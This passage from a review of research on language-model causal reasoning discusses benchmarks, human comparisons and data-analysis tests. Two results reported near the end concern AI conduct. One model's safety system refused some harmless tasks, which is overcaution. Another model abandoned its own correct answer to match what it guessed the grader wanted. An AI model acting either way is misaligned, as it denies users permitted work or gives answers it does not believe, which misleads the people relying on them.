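Yu and Zhou repeated the experiment on e-CARE, the everyday-causes test described earlier, and on CRASS, a set of 274 counterfactual questions that Jörg Frohberg and Frank Binder published in 2022. Each CRASS question has four answer choices for what would have happened if some detail of a situation had been different.

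CRASS and e-CARE don't come with formal causal models, so the program replaced every noun. The larger models' scores fell from 92% to 62% on CRASS and from 81% to 63% on e-CARE. These drops are much bigger than those on CLadder, but they can't be interpreted the same way.

Suppose a question describes a glass falling onto concrete and asks what would have happened if it had fallen onto a pillow. After the program replaces the nouns, an X1 falls onto an X2, and the question asks what would have happened if it had fallen onto an X3. Nobody can answer that, because the answer depends on what glass, concrete and pillows are like, and the original question tests whether someone can apply that knowledge.

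Yu and Zhou report that models' answers changed from right to wrong more often when an item lost more nouns. On e-CARE, the rate rose from 21% for items that lost at most two nouns to 37% for those that lost eight or more. They take this as a sign that models depend on familiar words, but missing information would produce the same pattern. Missing information would also explain why DeepSeek-R1 still lost about 15 points on each test even though it can reason before answering. Giving the altered questions to people would help separate the two explanations, since people's scores should also fall if the questions have become unanswerable.

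Another design keeps the words meaningful and changes the causal graph instead. *CausalFlip* (2026) builds pairs of causal structures for which the same types of question have opposite answers. In one pair, the first structure has Z causing both X and Y, and the second has X causing Y, with Z irrelevant. If both structures also use the same variable names, a model that answers from the names alone will get one answer right and the other wrong.

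### Stories told backwards

Researchers can also test a model with stories that contradict what it knows. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 short stories. Each story followed a causal chain, and the model had to say whether one event caused another, directly or indirectly.

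In the first experiment, some stories gave the events in causal order and others gave them in reverse. One reversed story begins with a charity fundraiser that happened "because of" a successful wine tasting, and then gives an art exhibition as the cause of the wine tasting. GPT-4o did very well on stories in causal order but much worse on reversed ones, especially long ones. It tended to treat the event mentioned first as the cause, even though the sentences stated the opposite.

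This habit may come from how people usually write. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024) found that models trained on text that mostly mentioned X before Y learned the order of the names instead of the causal relation between X and Y.

Yamin and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to put all the events into a single causal chain, and used a program to read the answers off the chain. On reversed stories, this worked roughly 50% better than asking GPT-4o directly. But the improvement disappeared when they gave GPT-4o its own chain together with the story and asked the question again.

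### Stories that contradict what the model believes

The second experiment put the events back in causal order and changed their content. In one story, a stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which leads to increased happiness, which improves cognitive function. If asked whether the job led to happiness, a model should answer yes, although its general knowledge suggests no.

The researchers also used CauseNet, a database of causal claims collected from Wikipedia and other web pages. They first asked GPT-4o which relations it would consider atypical, and about 5% qualified. For example, it thought it atypical for streambank erosion to raise prices. They then compared 100 stories containing such a relation with 100 that had none. The revised paper, *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding* (2026), gives GPT-4o's accuracy:

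| | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Answer read from the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's wording, no conflict | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o's wording, conflict | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Web sentences, no conflict | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Web sentences, conflict | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

The fall from 99.8% to 67.2% is good evidence that GPT-4o's general knowledge interfered with its answers. The question was about what was true "according to the hypothetical narrative", so general knowledge should not have affected the answers.

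The high scores in the last column are less impressive than they look. The prompt for the chain told GPT-4o to use every event and arrange them in one line, which reveals most of the structure. These stories were also all in causal order, so listing the events as they appeared would produce a perfect chain, the same shortcut that failed on the reversed stories. GPT-4o did extract good chains from the reversed stories, so it can't have relied on order every time, but Yamin and colleagues didn't test stories that were both reversed and contrary to common knowledge. When the graphs included forks and colliders, extracting the graph from CauseNet stories brought no significant improvement.

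Some of the stories built from web sentences are also questionable. One is meant to express the chain bankruptcy → bad credit → rejection → anger. Its sentence about anger describes a bully who resents being rejected, while its other sentences are about rejected loan applications. The chain implies that bankruptcy causes anger, but a careful reader would object that these are two different kinds of rejection. Graduate students reconstructed the intended chains for at least 97% of the stories, but they were given the events and asked to put them in order, so their results don't show how people would answer the yes/no questions.

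### Whether newer models still do this

The revised paper adds GPT-5 Thinking at a high reasoning setting. It did about as well on reversed stories as on those in causal order, and much better than the older models on stories that contradict common knowledge. Size alone had not helped, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far worse on these stories than the smaller Llama models. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the larger models' knowledge may have been harder to set aside because there was more of it.

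Reasoning doesn't always remove sensitivity to wording. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025) reworded questions from "Does A cause B?" to "Is B caused by A?" and found that models, including those designed for reasoning, often changed their answers.

Studies outside causal reasoning show large differences between models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared arguments whose correct verdict matches intuition with arguments whose correct verdict contradicts it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.4 points lower on the second kind, and a Qwen3 model with reasoning turned on scored 28 points lower. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), models turned tables of facts into sentences, and a judging model rated their output only 0.05 points lower on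 a five-point scale when the facts were false. The study used the judging model that agreed best with people. With another judge, the effect was three to four times as large.

### When the text should override what a reasoner knows

These experiments mark a model wrong when it answers from its own knowledge instead of the text, but the right response depends on what the user wants. If a user says "suppose that stress makes people happy", the model should accept the premise without evidence. It should also accept the premises of a novel or a logic puzzle, at least when the question is about what happens in it.

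A report about the real world is different, because it might be wrong. Suppose a model gives odds of 19 to 1 that a familiar drug helps patients, then reads an article claiming that it harms them. If such an article is nine times as likely to appear when the drug is harmful as when it helps, the odds fall to 19 to 9. The model should still give a 68% probability that the drug helps. Scoring this answer as a failure to follow the text would penalise good judgement.

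A hypothetical premise should override some known facts and leave others in place. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, ask where the Eiffel Tower would stand if Paris were in Italy. Their answer is Italy, which requires giving up one fact (Paris is in France) and keeping another (the tower is in Paris). An intervention in a structural causal model similarly replaces one equation and keeps the others.

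When a premise contradicted common knowledge and models had to combine it with stored facts, accuracy fell to around 50%, the level of guessing. But some of the questions don't clearly specify which stored facts still hold. In one, the model has to assume that excessive rain makes deserts expand, and then say whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti. The premise supports a yes, because cacti grow in deserts. But too much rain can still harm a cactus directly, and one of the prompts invited models to "extrapolate beyond the given context", so a no might reflect a reasonable reading of the question.

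A fair test would make clear whether the model should trust the text or its own knowledge, and penalise it for relying on the wrong one. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) did this with passages that contradicted a model's beliefs. When they told GPT-5.2 to answer only from the passage, it relied too much on memory, and implausible contradictions lowered its accuracy by about 31 points. When they told it to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, it relied too much on the text, and plausible contradictions lowered its accuracy from 89% to 34%.

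The way a false claim is presented also affects whether models follow it. In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), replacing a single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models more likely to give the false answer. This is partly sensible when the text is a report, since a detailed account can be better evidence than a bare assertion, but one sentence should be enough to set up a hypothetical.

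Variable names also deserve some weight when the task is to learn about the real world. In the number-prediction tests of *Variable names provide priors*, removing the correct names raised the models' error by 8.8 percentage points, and substituting names from an unrelated field raised it by 9.0. Misleading names did little more harm than no names, which suggests the models didn't follow them blindly.

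The best answer to the question about sisters and cholesterol depends on whether it is asked about a puzzle or about real patients. In CLadder's story, having a sister lowers the chance of low cholesterol by 12.5 percentage points. A statistician who got that figure from real patients would doubt the assumption that the treatment affects cholesterol only by changing who has a sister, and would be right to trust prior knowledge over the calculation.

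## Comparing models with people on the same causal judgements

Most of the tests so far score a model against an answer key. CLadder can have a key because each question supplies its probabilities, but outside benchmarks people usually have to judge causes without being given probabilities. Psychologists have long studied these judgements, and several groups have recently put the same questions to language models. How well the models do depends on whether we compare them with the formally correct answer or with the judgement of competent people. These can conflict because people make systematic errors about causes.

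### Two causes of one effect

Rehder and Waldmann (2017), in *Failures of explaining away and screening off*, taught people simple causal systems and then asked them to judge probabilities. Later studies reuse the answers of 48 undergraduates who learned about economics, the weather or society. In one version, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility, so the graph is a collider. After a test on the material, the students answered eleven questions by moving a slider between 0 and 100. For example, they might judge how likely high urbanisation is in a society with high mobility and normal interest in religion.

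Suppose that half of all societies are highly urbanised, half have low interest in religion, and the two traits are independent. Each trait causes high mobility 80% of the time, and nothing else causes it. Out of 100 societies, 25 have both traits, and 24 of those have high mobility. Another 50 have exactly one, and 40 of those have high mobility. The last 25 have neither, and none of them has high mobility.

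If we don't know a society's mobility, learning its interest in religion doesn't change the probability that it is urbanised, which stays at 50%. The two causes are *independent*. Among the 64 societies with high mobility, 44 are urbanised, or 69%. Among the 44 societies with both high mobility and low interest in religion, only 24 are urbanised, or 55%. The probability falls because low interest in religion already explains the mobility, an effect psychologists call *explaining away*. If a society with high mobility has normal interest in religion, urbanisation is the only explanation left, so its probability rises to 100%.

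The students had none of these numbers, so their questions have no single correct answer. Someone who thinks that each cause works half the time, and that other things produce high mobility in 40% of societies, will give very different answers:

| Chance of high urbanisation, given high mobility | Nothing else known | Other cause present | Other cause absent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes work 80% of the time, no other causes | 69% | 55% | 100% | 45 points |
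| Causes work 50% of the time, other causes common | 58% | 55% | 64% | 9 points |

Both sets of answers are correct given their assumptions. Researchers can still check whether someone's answers are consistent with each other, much as Maasch and colleagues did with the party puzzle.

The students' gap was about nine points. *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) describes this as typical of people, who explain away, but less than the causal structure predicts. The second row shows that a nine-point gap isn't an error in itself.

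The students' other mistake is harder to excuse. They judged one cause more likely when the other was present, even before they knew anything about the effect, and no choice of strengths or base rates for two independent causes can produce that. Rehder and Waldmann call it the "rich-get-richer" principle. Real-world knowledge, such as that cities are less religious, doesn't seem to explain the mistake, because other students learned versions with the adjectives switched (high urbanisation lowers mobility, for example) and their answers did not differ significantly.

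### Four models and 48 students

In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) gave the eleven questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each prompt contained the whole story, one question and an instruction to answer only with a number. The rank correlation with the students' answers was 0.76 for Gemini, 0.68 for Claude, 0.66 for GPT-4o and 0.39 for GPT-3.5.

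Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o rated the likelihood of each cause at about 50 whether or not the other was present, as independence requires. GPT-3.5's ratings violated independence more than the students' did.

Results for explaining away were more mixed. In the worked example, the probability of urbanisation falls by 14 points when the other cause is present and rises by 31 when it is absent, and no model got both changes fully right. When the other cause was present, Gemini clearly lowered its estimate, GPT-4o lowered its estimate only slightly, and Claude raised its estimate. When the other cause was absent, GPT-4o and Claude raised their estimates a lot, but Gemini raised its estimate by less than two points.

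The researchers also fitted a causal model to each set of answers, choosing the base rates and causal strengths that matched best. The fitted and actual answers correlated at 0.88 for Gemini and GPT-4o, 0.83 for Claude and 0.77 for the students. The researchers say that if we accept such causal models as the standard for correct reasoning, these three language models reasoned more accurately than people.

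That comparison is a bit unfair to the students, because the researchers fitted each student separately and one person's eleven slider positions are noisy, especially when the slider starts at 50. But the students did explain away too little, judging by their own other answers. Putting their average fitted values back into the causal model gives a gap of about 18 points between "other cause absent" and "other cause present", twice the gap they showed.

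One explanation comes from the mutation sampler, a psychological model in which a reasoner imagines a situation where everything is present or everything is absent, then changes it step by step. Someone who stops after a few steps is still influenced by the starting point, so the causes seem to occur together. The best fit was about four steps for the students and 26 or more for the language models, enough for the starting point to hardly matter.

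These rankings depend on details of the set-up. In a February 2025 draft of the same paper, GPT-4o explained away most strongly and Gemini didn't do it at all. Gemini's answers also had the lowest correlation with the students' (0.37), but in the published version they had the highest. The draft calls the model only "Gemini-Pro", so it may have been an older one. The prompt printed in the draft also includes an explanation of why each cause has its effect, which is missing from the published prompt.

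### More models, invented names and irrelevant text

Dettki (2025), in *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, extended the comparison to 30 models, apparently counting some GPT-5 models more than once at different reasoning settings. The analysis used a *noisy-OR* model, in which the effect fails to occur only if every cause that is present fails to produce it and nothing in the background produces it either:

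P(E=1 | C₁, C₂) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂.

Here m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the two causes, and b, the *leak*, is the chance that the effect happens without them. In the table above, the first row has m = 0.8 and b = 0, and the second has m = 0.5 and b = 0.4.

Of the 30 models, 27 explained away, 24 of them more strongly than the students. Eight violated independence by more than five points when they had to answer immediately. Step-by-step reasoning helped most of those eight, though it made a few worse, including Claude 3.5 Haiku. The students' answers were more orderly than the earlier fits suggested. When Dettki predicted each answer from the other ten, the noisy-OR model explained 94% of the variation in the students' answers and 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best language model.

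Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, tested whether the result holds when the text changes. They gave more than 20 models each question in eight versions, with real variable names or random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig", with or without irrelevant text, and with an immediate answer or step-by-step reasoning. The irrelevant text was either mock Latin or a sentence from another story, such as a remark about interest rates.

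Most models again explained away more than the students and respected independence. Irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many models and made them violate independence more often, though still less often than the students did. Step-by-step reasoning largely restored explaining away. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same pattern of answers in all eight versions. The answers of the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were erratic when it had to respond at once but became steady when it could reason first.

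A model's training data can't have included anything about u8jzPde0Ig, so recalled facts about the variables can't explain these results. But the data could have covered explaining away, which is a textbook topic. The study also doesn't show whether models are more easily distracted than people, because nobody gave the students the altered versions.

### Is stronger explaining away better?

The two noisy-OR papers trace much of the difference between models and students to the leak, which is the probability that the effect occurs when none of the stated causes is present. Dettki, Wu and Rehder subtract the leak from the average strength of the causes, which gives a number between −1 and 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored close to 1, so their answers implied that the stated causes always produce the effect and that nothing else does. Most of the other models also scored higher than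 the students, who allowed for causes that the story didn't mention.

Under Gemini's assumptions, and with base rates of 50%, the gap is 50 points, the largest these base rates allow. Very strong explaining away can therefore come from assuming that the story names every cause. That assumption is right for a logic puzzle but strange for social mobility, which has many causes besides urbanisation and religion. A doctor who reasoned this way about a patient with a fever would consider only two infections and, after ruling out one, be certain of the other.

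Both papers acknowledge that a low leak isn't always right and that their prompts don't say whether to consider unmentioned causes, so the students and the models may have been answering different questions. The finding about independence doesn't have this problem, which makes it the better evidence that models avoid a human error. A useful follow-up would state in the prompt either that mobility has no other causes or that it has many. A competent reasoner should explain away strongly in the first case and weakly in the second.

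### Soup, stew and the north side of a painting

In a study of more ordinary situations, people and models made many of the same mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short scenarios with two possible completions. People chose the right completion 71% of the time. Gemma 4 31B, the most accurate open model apart from DeepSeek-R1, did about as well. GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90%.

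Accuracy changed with details that shouldn't matter. In one scenario, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and people choose whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. The right answer is "colder", since the coffee isn't on the stove, and 79% of people chose it. When the scenario used stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% did. Such substitutions also changed the models' accuracy, and the ones that affected models overlapped moderately with the ones that affected people.

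The errors weren't careless. When people in a second group later returned to the questions they had got wrong, they tended to repeat their answers and even defend them. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday causal reasoning, in people and models alike, relies heavily on matching a situation to familiar patterns.

I think the stew result instead shows that nearly everyone understood the story in the same way, because people who guessed would get half of the answers right and the score was below 1%. A storyteller who mentions a stove and a stew usually means that someone is about to heat the stew, whereas coffee more often comes to the table hot. If people assumed that the stew was about to be heated, "warmer" is a sensible answer, and they would naturally repeat and defend it.

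People also made mistakes on items where this excuse doesn't apply. If a painting is north of Ali and Ali turns around, the painting is still north of Ali. People got 58% of such questions right for nearby objects and 64% for distant ones such as Chicago. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that a painting brings to mind a room, where people think in terms of front and back instead of compass directions. They say that people therefore did better on front-and-back questions when the object was close, but in their figures people got 67% of those questions right for nearby objects and 75% for distant ones.

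They also looked inside Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers were most like people's. Some of its attention heads (components that move information between words) responded mainly to content, such as a change from "painting" to "mountain", and others mainly to relations, such as a change from "north" to "south". Switching off the content heads made the model's answers much less human-like, while switching off the relation heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. This supports their account of Gemma, but a reasoner with a good causal model would also need to know what the words in a question mean, such as "stew". The result also can't show how people arrive at their answers.

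### From "sensitive to wording" to "not reasoning"

Critics often argue that irrelevant details wouldn't affect a system with a real causal model, so language models, which are affected by them, don't reason. Studdiford and Lupyan reply that by this argument people don't reason either. Their reply works against the general argument, because a changed answer shows only that this answer depended on the irrelevant detail. The system may still be able to reason correctly in other circumstances. As they point out, a person who puts a painting on the wrong side can step back and see the mistake.

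So a test of robustness should give the model a chance to reflect too. GPT-5.2's answers to CLadder questions flipped when researchers deleted single words, but its reasoning mode was apparently off. In the collider studies, step-by-step reasoning made many models steadier.

Human errors don't excuse every kind of fragility in models. People answer differently about stew and coffee because the two bring different situations to mind. Nobody has shown that people's answers also flip when an unimportant word is removed from a probability question, and I doubt they would.

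The 71% is also a low bar. It comes from online workers who answered 55 short questions each, whereas the two PhD students who tried CounterBench averaged 98%. The best models in Studdiford and Lupyan's study were less like people because they were more accurate. In a tool for analysing hospital data, accuracy should matter more than resemblance to people. When a question states everything needed to answer it, responses should be scored against the formal answer. Human answers are most useful for checking the answer key. If 99% of people disagree with the key, the question probably doesn't mean what its author intended.

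### Any one object, or both together

Developmental psychologists test causal reasoning, even in small children, with a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. The child has to find out which objects are blickets. Any one blicket is enough under an OR rule, while an AND rule requires all of them together. Adults tend to assume OR even when the evidence favours AND, and preschool children are better at accepting AND.

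*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned the blicket test into a text game. The model puts objects on the machine or takes them off, is told whether the machine lights up, and later answers questions about which objects are blickets and what the rule is. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, reliably found OR rules but struggled with AND rules, even when the evidence for AND was as strong or stronger. This bias persisted across model families, sizes and prompts. The models drew conclusions from evidence more like adults than like children.

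This bias would therefore count as normal if the standard were typical adults, but as a failure if it were four-year-olds. Adults also do better than the older experiments suggested. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) had 102 adults choose their own tests on four objects, two of which were blickets (under another name). Another 102 watched tests that someone else had chosen. Under the AND rule, 69% of the first group identified the right objects, compared with 45% of the second.

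Six models played the same game. The table gives the share of games in which the player got both the objects and the rule right.

| | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults choosing their own tests | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 4% | 46% |

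Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models did worse under the AND rule than the "top" human players, whom they define as people with perfect scores. No model could have beaten that group. GPT-5 did better than the average adult, and its successful AND games took about ten tests, compared with eleven for people. The model figures are rough, since each comes from six arrangements of blickets played four times.

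Samiei and colleagues also say that AND rules need more evidence, because one successful test of A and B together could mean that A alone is enough. This is true for a player who starts with an empty machine and adds objects. Suppose A and B are the blickets. Testing the four objects singly solves the OR game, since A and B light the machine and C and D don't. In the AND game, the same four tests all fail, and 11 possible sets of blickets remain. But if the player starts with all four objects and leaves out a different one in each test, four tests solve the AND game, because the machine goes dark only when A or B is missing. In the OR game, it never goes dark in these tests. Neither rule is harder in principle. AND is harder for players who habitually test objects one by one, which suits a player who already expects OR.

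GX-Chen and colleagues found a remedy that fits this explanation. They had the model list many different hypotheses, treated them all as equally likely, and told it to choose actions that would rule out as many as possible. In games with eight objects, the gap between AND and OR disappeared once the list was long enough.

The gap may also have closed by itself in newer agents. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), every agent solved the plain AND and OR games in every run. But those agents were told from the start that the rule was one of the two, while the 2025 prompt mentioned only "some hidden rule". Newer agents may have lost the bias, or being told that AND was possible may have been enough for them to succeed.

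## Causal questions that require data analysis and study design

In most of the tests so far, the question supplies the facts or figures needed for the answer. An analyst who has only a data file must choose a comparison, justify it, calculate the effect and say how uncertain it is. The analyst could get a wrong estimate by adjusting for the wrong variable or making a coding error, and could also get the right estimate by luck.

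### Scoring the design and the number separately

*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) scores study design and data analysis separately. It has 174 questions about 139 real datasets, taken from 73 published papers and three textbooks. The model gets the question, the data and a description of the columns. It must return an estimate with a standard error, and a specification that names the research design, the treatment, the outcome, the control variables and the exact quantity to estimate. A specification is fully correct only if every part matches the reference.

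OpenAI's GPT-5.3, which could write and run code, named the right design for 81% of the questions but gave a fully correct specification for only 38%. Even so, 83% of its estimates fell within the reference analysis's confidence interval, and about 1% had the wrong sign.

### A letter that gets people to vote

One question is whether voting in a November 2007 election made people more likely to vote in a primary two months later. Comparing people who voted in November with people who didn't would be misleading, because people who care about politics tend to vote in both elections. But a campaign had sent letters to randomly selected households, encouraging them to vote in November.

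Suppose, using invented figures, that the letters raised turnout from 30% to 35% in November and from 20% to 21% in January. If a letter could affect January turnout only by getting someone to vote in November, and if it discouraged nobody from voting, the extra point in January must come from the 5% of people who voted in November because of the letters. For those people, voting in November raised the chance of voting in January by 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

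The letter is an *instrumental variable*, something that changes the treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. The 20-point effect is a *local average treatment effect*, which applies only to people whose behaviour the letter changed. If the specification listed the letter as the treatment, the estimate would instead be the effect of sending letters, which is one point.

The benchmark's question is about people "whose November 2007 turnout is changed by the study's experimental encouragement", which largely reveals the design. GPT-5.3 missed the instrument in another study, on whether having sisters shapes men's views of gender roles. The share of sisters in a family can depend on the parents' choices, for example if they keep having children until they have a son. The study therefore used the sex of the next-younger sibling, which is close to random, as an instrument for that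 share. GPT-5.3 identified the treatment and outcome, but without the instrument its specification left out the main reason to believe the estimate.

### Why the specifications failed

| Design | Questions | Right design | Fully correct | Median error of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 67 | 94% | 60% | 10% |
| Regression discontinuity | 44 | 95% | 11% | 21% |
| Instrumental variable | 22 | 86% | 36% | 50% |
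| Adjustment for measured confounders | 40 | 40% | 30% | 4% |

Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group. Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, such as candidates who barely won and candidates who barely lost. GPT-5.3 correctly answered the remaining question, which was about a randomised trial.

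The 11% score for regression discontinuity mostly reflects a difference in labels. The answer key calls the effect at the cutoff a "conditional average treatment effect", and GPT-5.3 called it a local average treatment effect on 28 of the 44 questions. Sawarni and colleagues say the model confused it with the effect that an instrumental variable estimates. But econometricians often call the effect at a cutoff "local" too, so the model may have used a different convention. If those 28 specifications were otherwise correct, accepting the label would raise the overall score from 38% to 54%.

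The 40% in the last row comes from a single dataset, on home visits to infants. It accounts for 24 of GPT-5.3's 33 wrong designs, and each time the model classified the study as a randomised trial and listed no controls. Sawarni and colleagues think the word "assignment" in the questions caused the mistake. Memorisation could also explain it. The data come from the Infant Health and Development Program, which was a randomised trial, but the version statisticians usually use to test methods leaves out some of the treated children in a non-random way, so a fair comparison requires adjustment. A model that had memorised details of the programme but not the alteration would give this wrong answer. On the other 150 questions, GPT-5.3 chose the right design 94% of the time.

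The model named the wrong design most often for the questions in that row, yet the estimates for those questions had the smallest errors. Scoring only the final number would not have revealed the design errors.

Other failures are harder to excuse, such as the 42 questions on which GPT-5.3 left out controls that the reference required. In a study of gender quotas and health spending, for example, it omitted a country's past level of democracy. Sawarni and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the details of research design, not computation. That is probably right about the missing controls, but the 38% also reflects terminology and one repeated mistake. They also acknowledge that a dataset may support several defensible designs, while the answer key includes only one.

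### Published studies and invented ones

A model may have read the papers behind these questions, including their designs and results. Even a secret answer key would be limited, because it contains another analyst's estimate and nobody knows the true effect.

Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, avoid both problems by inventing the studies. Their program builds each one in four steps:

1. It draws a causal graph from a set of basic patterns, sometimes joining several together.
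2. A language model names the variables and writes a story about them. Further checks compare the names and the story with the graph.
3. The program gives each variable an equation, which completes the SCM, and generates the data.
4. In many problems, it replaces some variables with noisy measurements. The true values appear only in a small part of the data, which the model can use to work out how the measurements relate to them.

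The model can write and run code in a sandbox without internet access. Tasks cover all three levels of the causal hierarchy, from predicting an outcome to estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. The program has access to the SCM, so it can calculate the true effect and check whether the graph and the data determine that effect. If they don't, the correct answer is to abstain.

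This design makes CausalDS less realistic, because real datasets rarely come with a story that lays out the causal arrows. The arrows are so clear in the CausalDS stories that twelve models recovered the graph perfectly in 606 of 612 attempts. In the study of sisters, the difficulty was noticing that the sex of the next child is nearly random, which a CausalDS story would have made explicit. CausalDS therefore tests what a model can conclude from a known graph, but barely tests whether the model would find the right graph by itself.

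Leban and colleagues also tested whether the story affects the results, using ten problems, each told as four different stories with the same underlying numbers. Kimi K2.6's results changed substantially between stories on one problem, and the weaker Qwen 3.6's changed substantially on three. On one problem, both models wrongly declined to answer under the same two stories, so the wording can still affect whether a model answers.

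### Results by model

Leban and colleagues ran two exams three times each. The "realistic" exam has 100 tasks, whose mix of graphs and variable types is based partly on published research. The hard exam has 200 tasks, most of them with very noisy measurements. The overall score combines failures on pass/fail questions with the size of numerical errors, so lower is better. The abstention columns give the share of correct decisions on questions where the model should have abstained or did abstain. The table shows eight of the twelve models.

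| | Score, realistic | Score, hard | Abstention, realistic | Abstention, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21 | 0.73 | 96% | 99% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 46% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.28 | 0.96 | 59% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.28 | 0.64 | 48% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 52% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.35 | 1.14 | 60% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.56 | 1.42 | 73% | 73% |
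| Gemma 4 26B | 0.66 | 1.59 | 29% | 35% |

Small score differences on the realistic exam mean little. Leban and colleagues estimate that a new set of 100 tasks could reorder the models in second through seventh place. Claude Fable 5.1 also lost points on this exam because its provider's safety system refused some harmless tasks. For the hard exam, the researchers removed every scene that triggered such a refusal from Fable, so these refusals did not lower its score there.

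GPT-6 Astra made the best decisions about when to abstain but ranked fourth on the hard exam because of its confidence intervals. For a 95% interval from L to U and a true effect τ, the penalty before scaling is the width, U − L, plus 40 times the distance by which the interval misses τ. In the hospital example, where the true effect is ten points, an interval from 4 to 16 has a penalty of 12. An interval from 11 to 13 is narrower but misses the true effect by one point, so its penalty is 2 + 40 × 1 = 42.

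All the models were overconfident. Across both exams, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 39% of the time. The figure was 79% with clean measurements and 29% with the noisiest. In almost three quarters of the misses, the estimate was close to the truth but the interval was too narrow, typically by a factor of 2.7. Many of these intervals presumably allowed for chance variation between rows of data, such as patients or farms, but allowed too little for error in reconstructing the badly measured variables. A benchmark that checked only the estimates would have counted most of these answers as good.

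### When an instrument isn't enough

The most common reasoning error was treating an effect as identifiable when it wasn't. In one problem, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil permeability, which nobody measured, affects both irrigation and erosion. The question is about the average effect of irrigation across all fields.

The subsidy is an instrument, like the letter to voters. It can identify the effect of irrigation on fields that farmers irrigate because of the subsidy, but other fields may respond differently. The voting question could be answered because it was only about people influenced by the letter. The irrigation question is about every field, so the correct response is that the effect can't be identified.

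GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro got this right on all three runs, but seven models got it wrong every time. Kimi K2.6 worked out the correct answer and then rejected it, guessing that the question came from a course that expected a simpler answer. Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that the variables' effects simply add up. That assumption would make the average effect identifiable, but the story doesn't state it.

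An economist might make the same assumption and state it. The question doesn't specify whether such assumptions are allowed, and the answer format has no room for them. This matters for the overall results because 502 of the 796 errors of this kind involved a graph built around an instrument. In problems where a hidden confounder showed up only in two indirect measurements, ten of the twelve models correctly abstained more than 92% of the time. So most models can recognise that a question has no answer, but they often fail to when the graph includes an instrument.

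The opposite error, declining a question that can be answered, mostly happened with *front-door* graphs. In these graphs, a hidden variable affects both treatment and outcome, but the treatment works only through an observed intermediate variable that the hidden one doesn't affect. An analyst can still estimate the treatment's effect on the outcome by estimating its effect on the intermediate variable and that variable's effect on the outcome, then combining the two. Models that declined often identified the hidden confounder but didn't analyze the graph further.

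### Statistical traps, with and without code

*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents CausalPitfalls, a benchmark that tests whether models are misled by well-known problems such as Simpson's paradox and selection on a collider. It has 75 questions and 75 simulated datasets. Ten models answered the questions once from the raw data alone and once after writing code to analyse it. GPT-4o graded the answers against a marking scheme.

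| | Raw data only | With code |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 32% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 14% | 8% |

The detailed scores don't show the substantial gains from code that the paper's summary reports for every kind of task. Code raised GPT-4.1's score on confounding and selection from 17% to 47%, but it lowered o4-mini's score on working out causal structure from 37% to 27%. It also hurt the weakest models, whose programs often failed to run. Letting those models fix their code once returned their scores to about what they were without code. All these models are old, and current ones write much better code.

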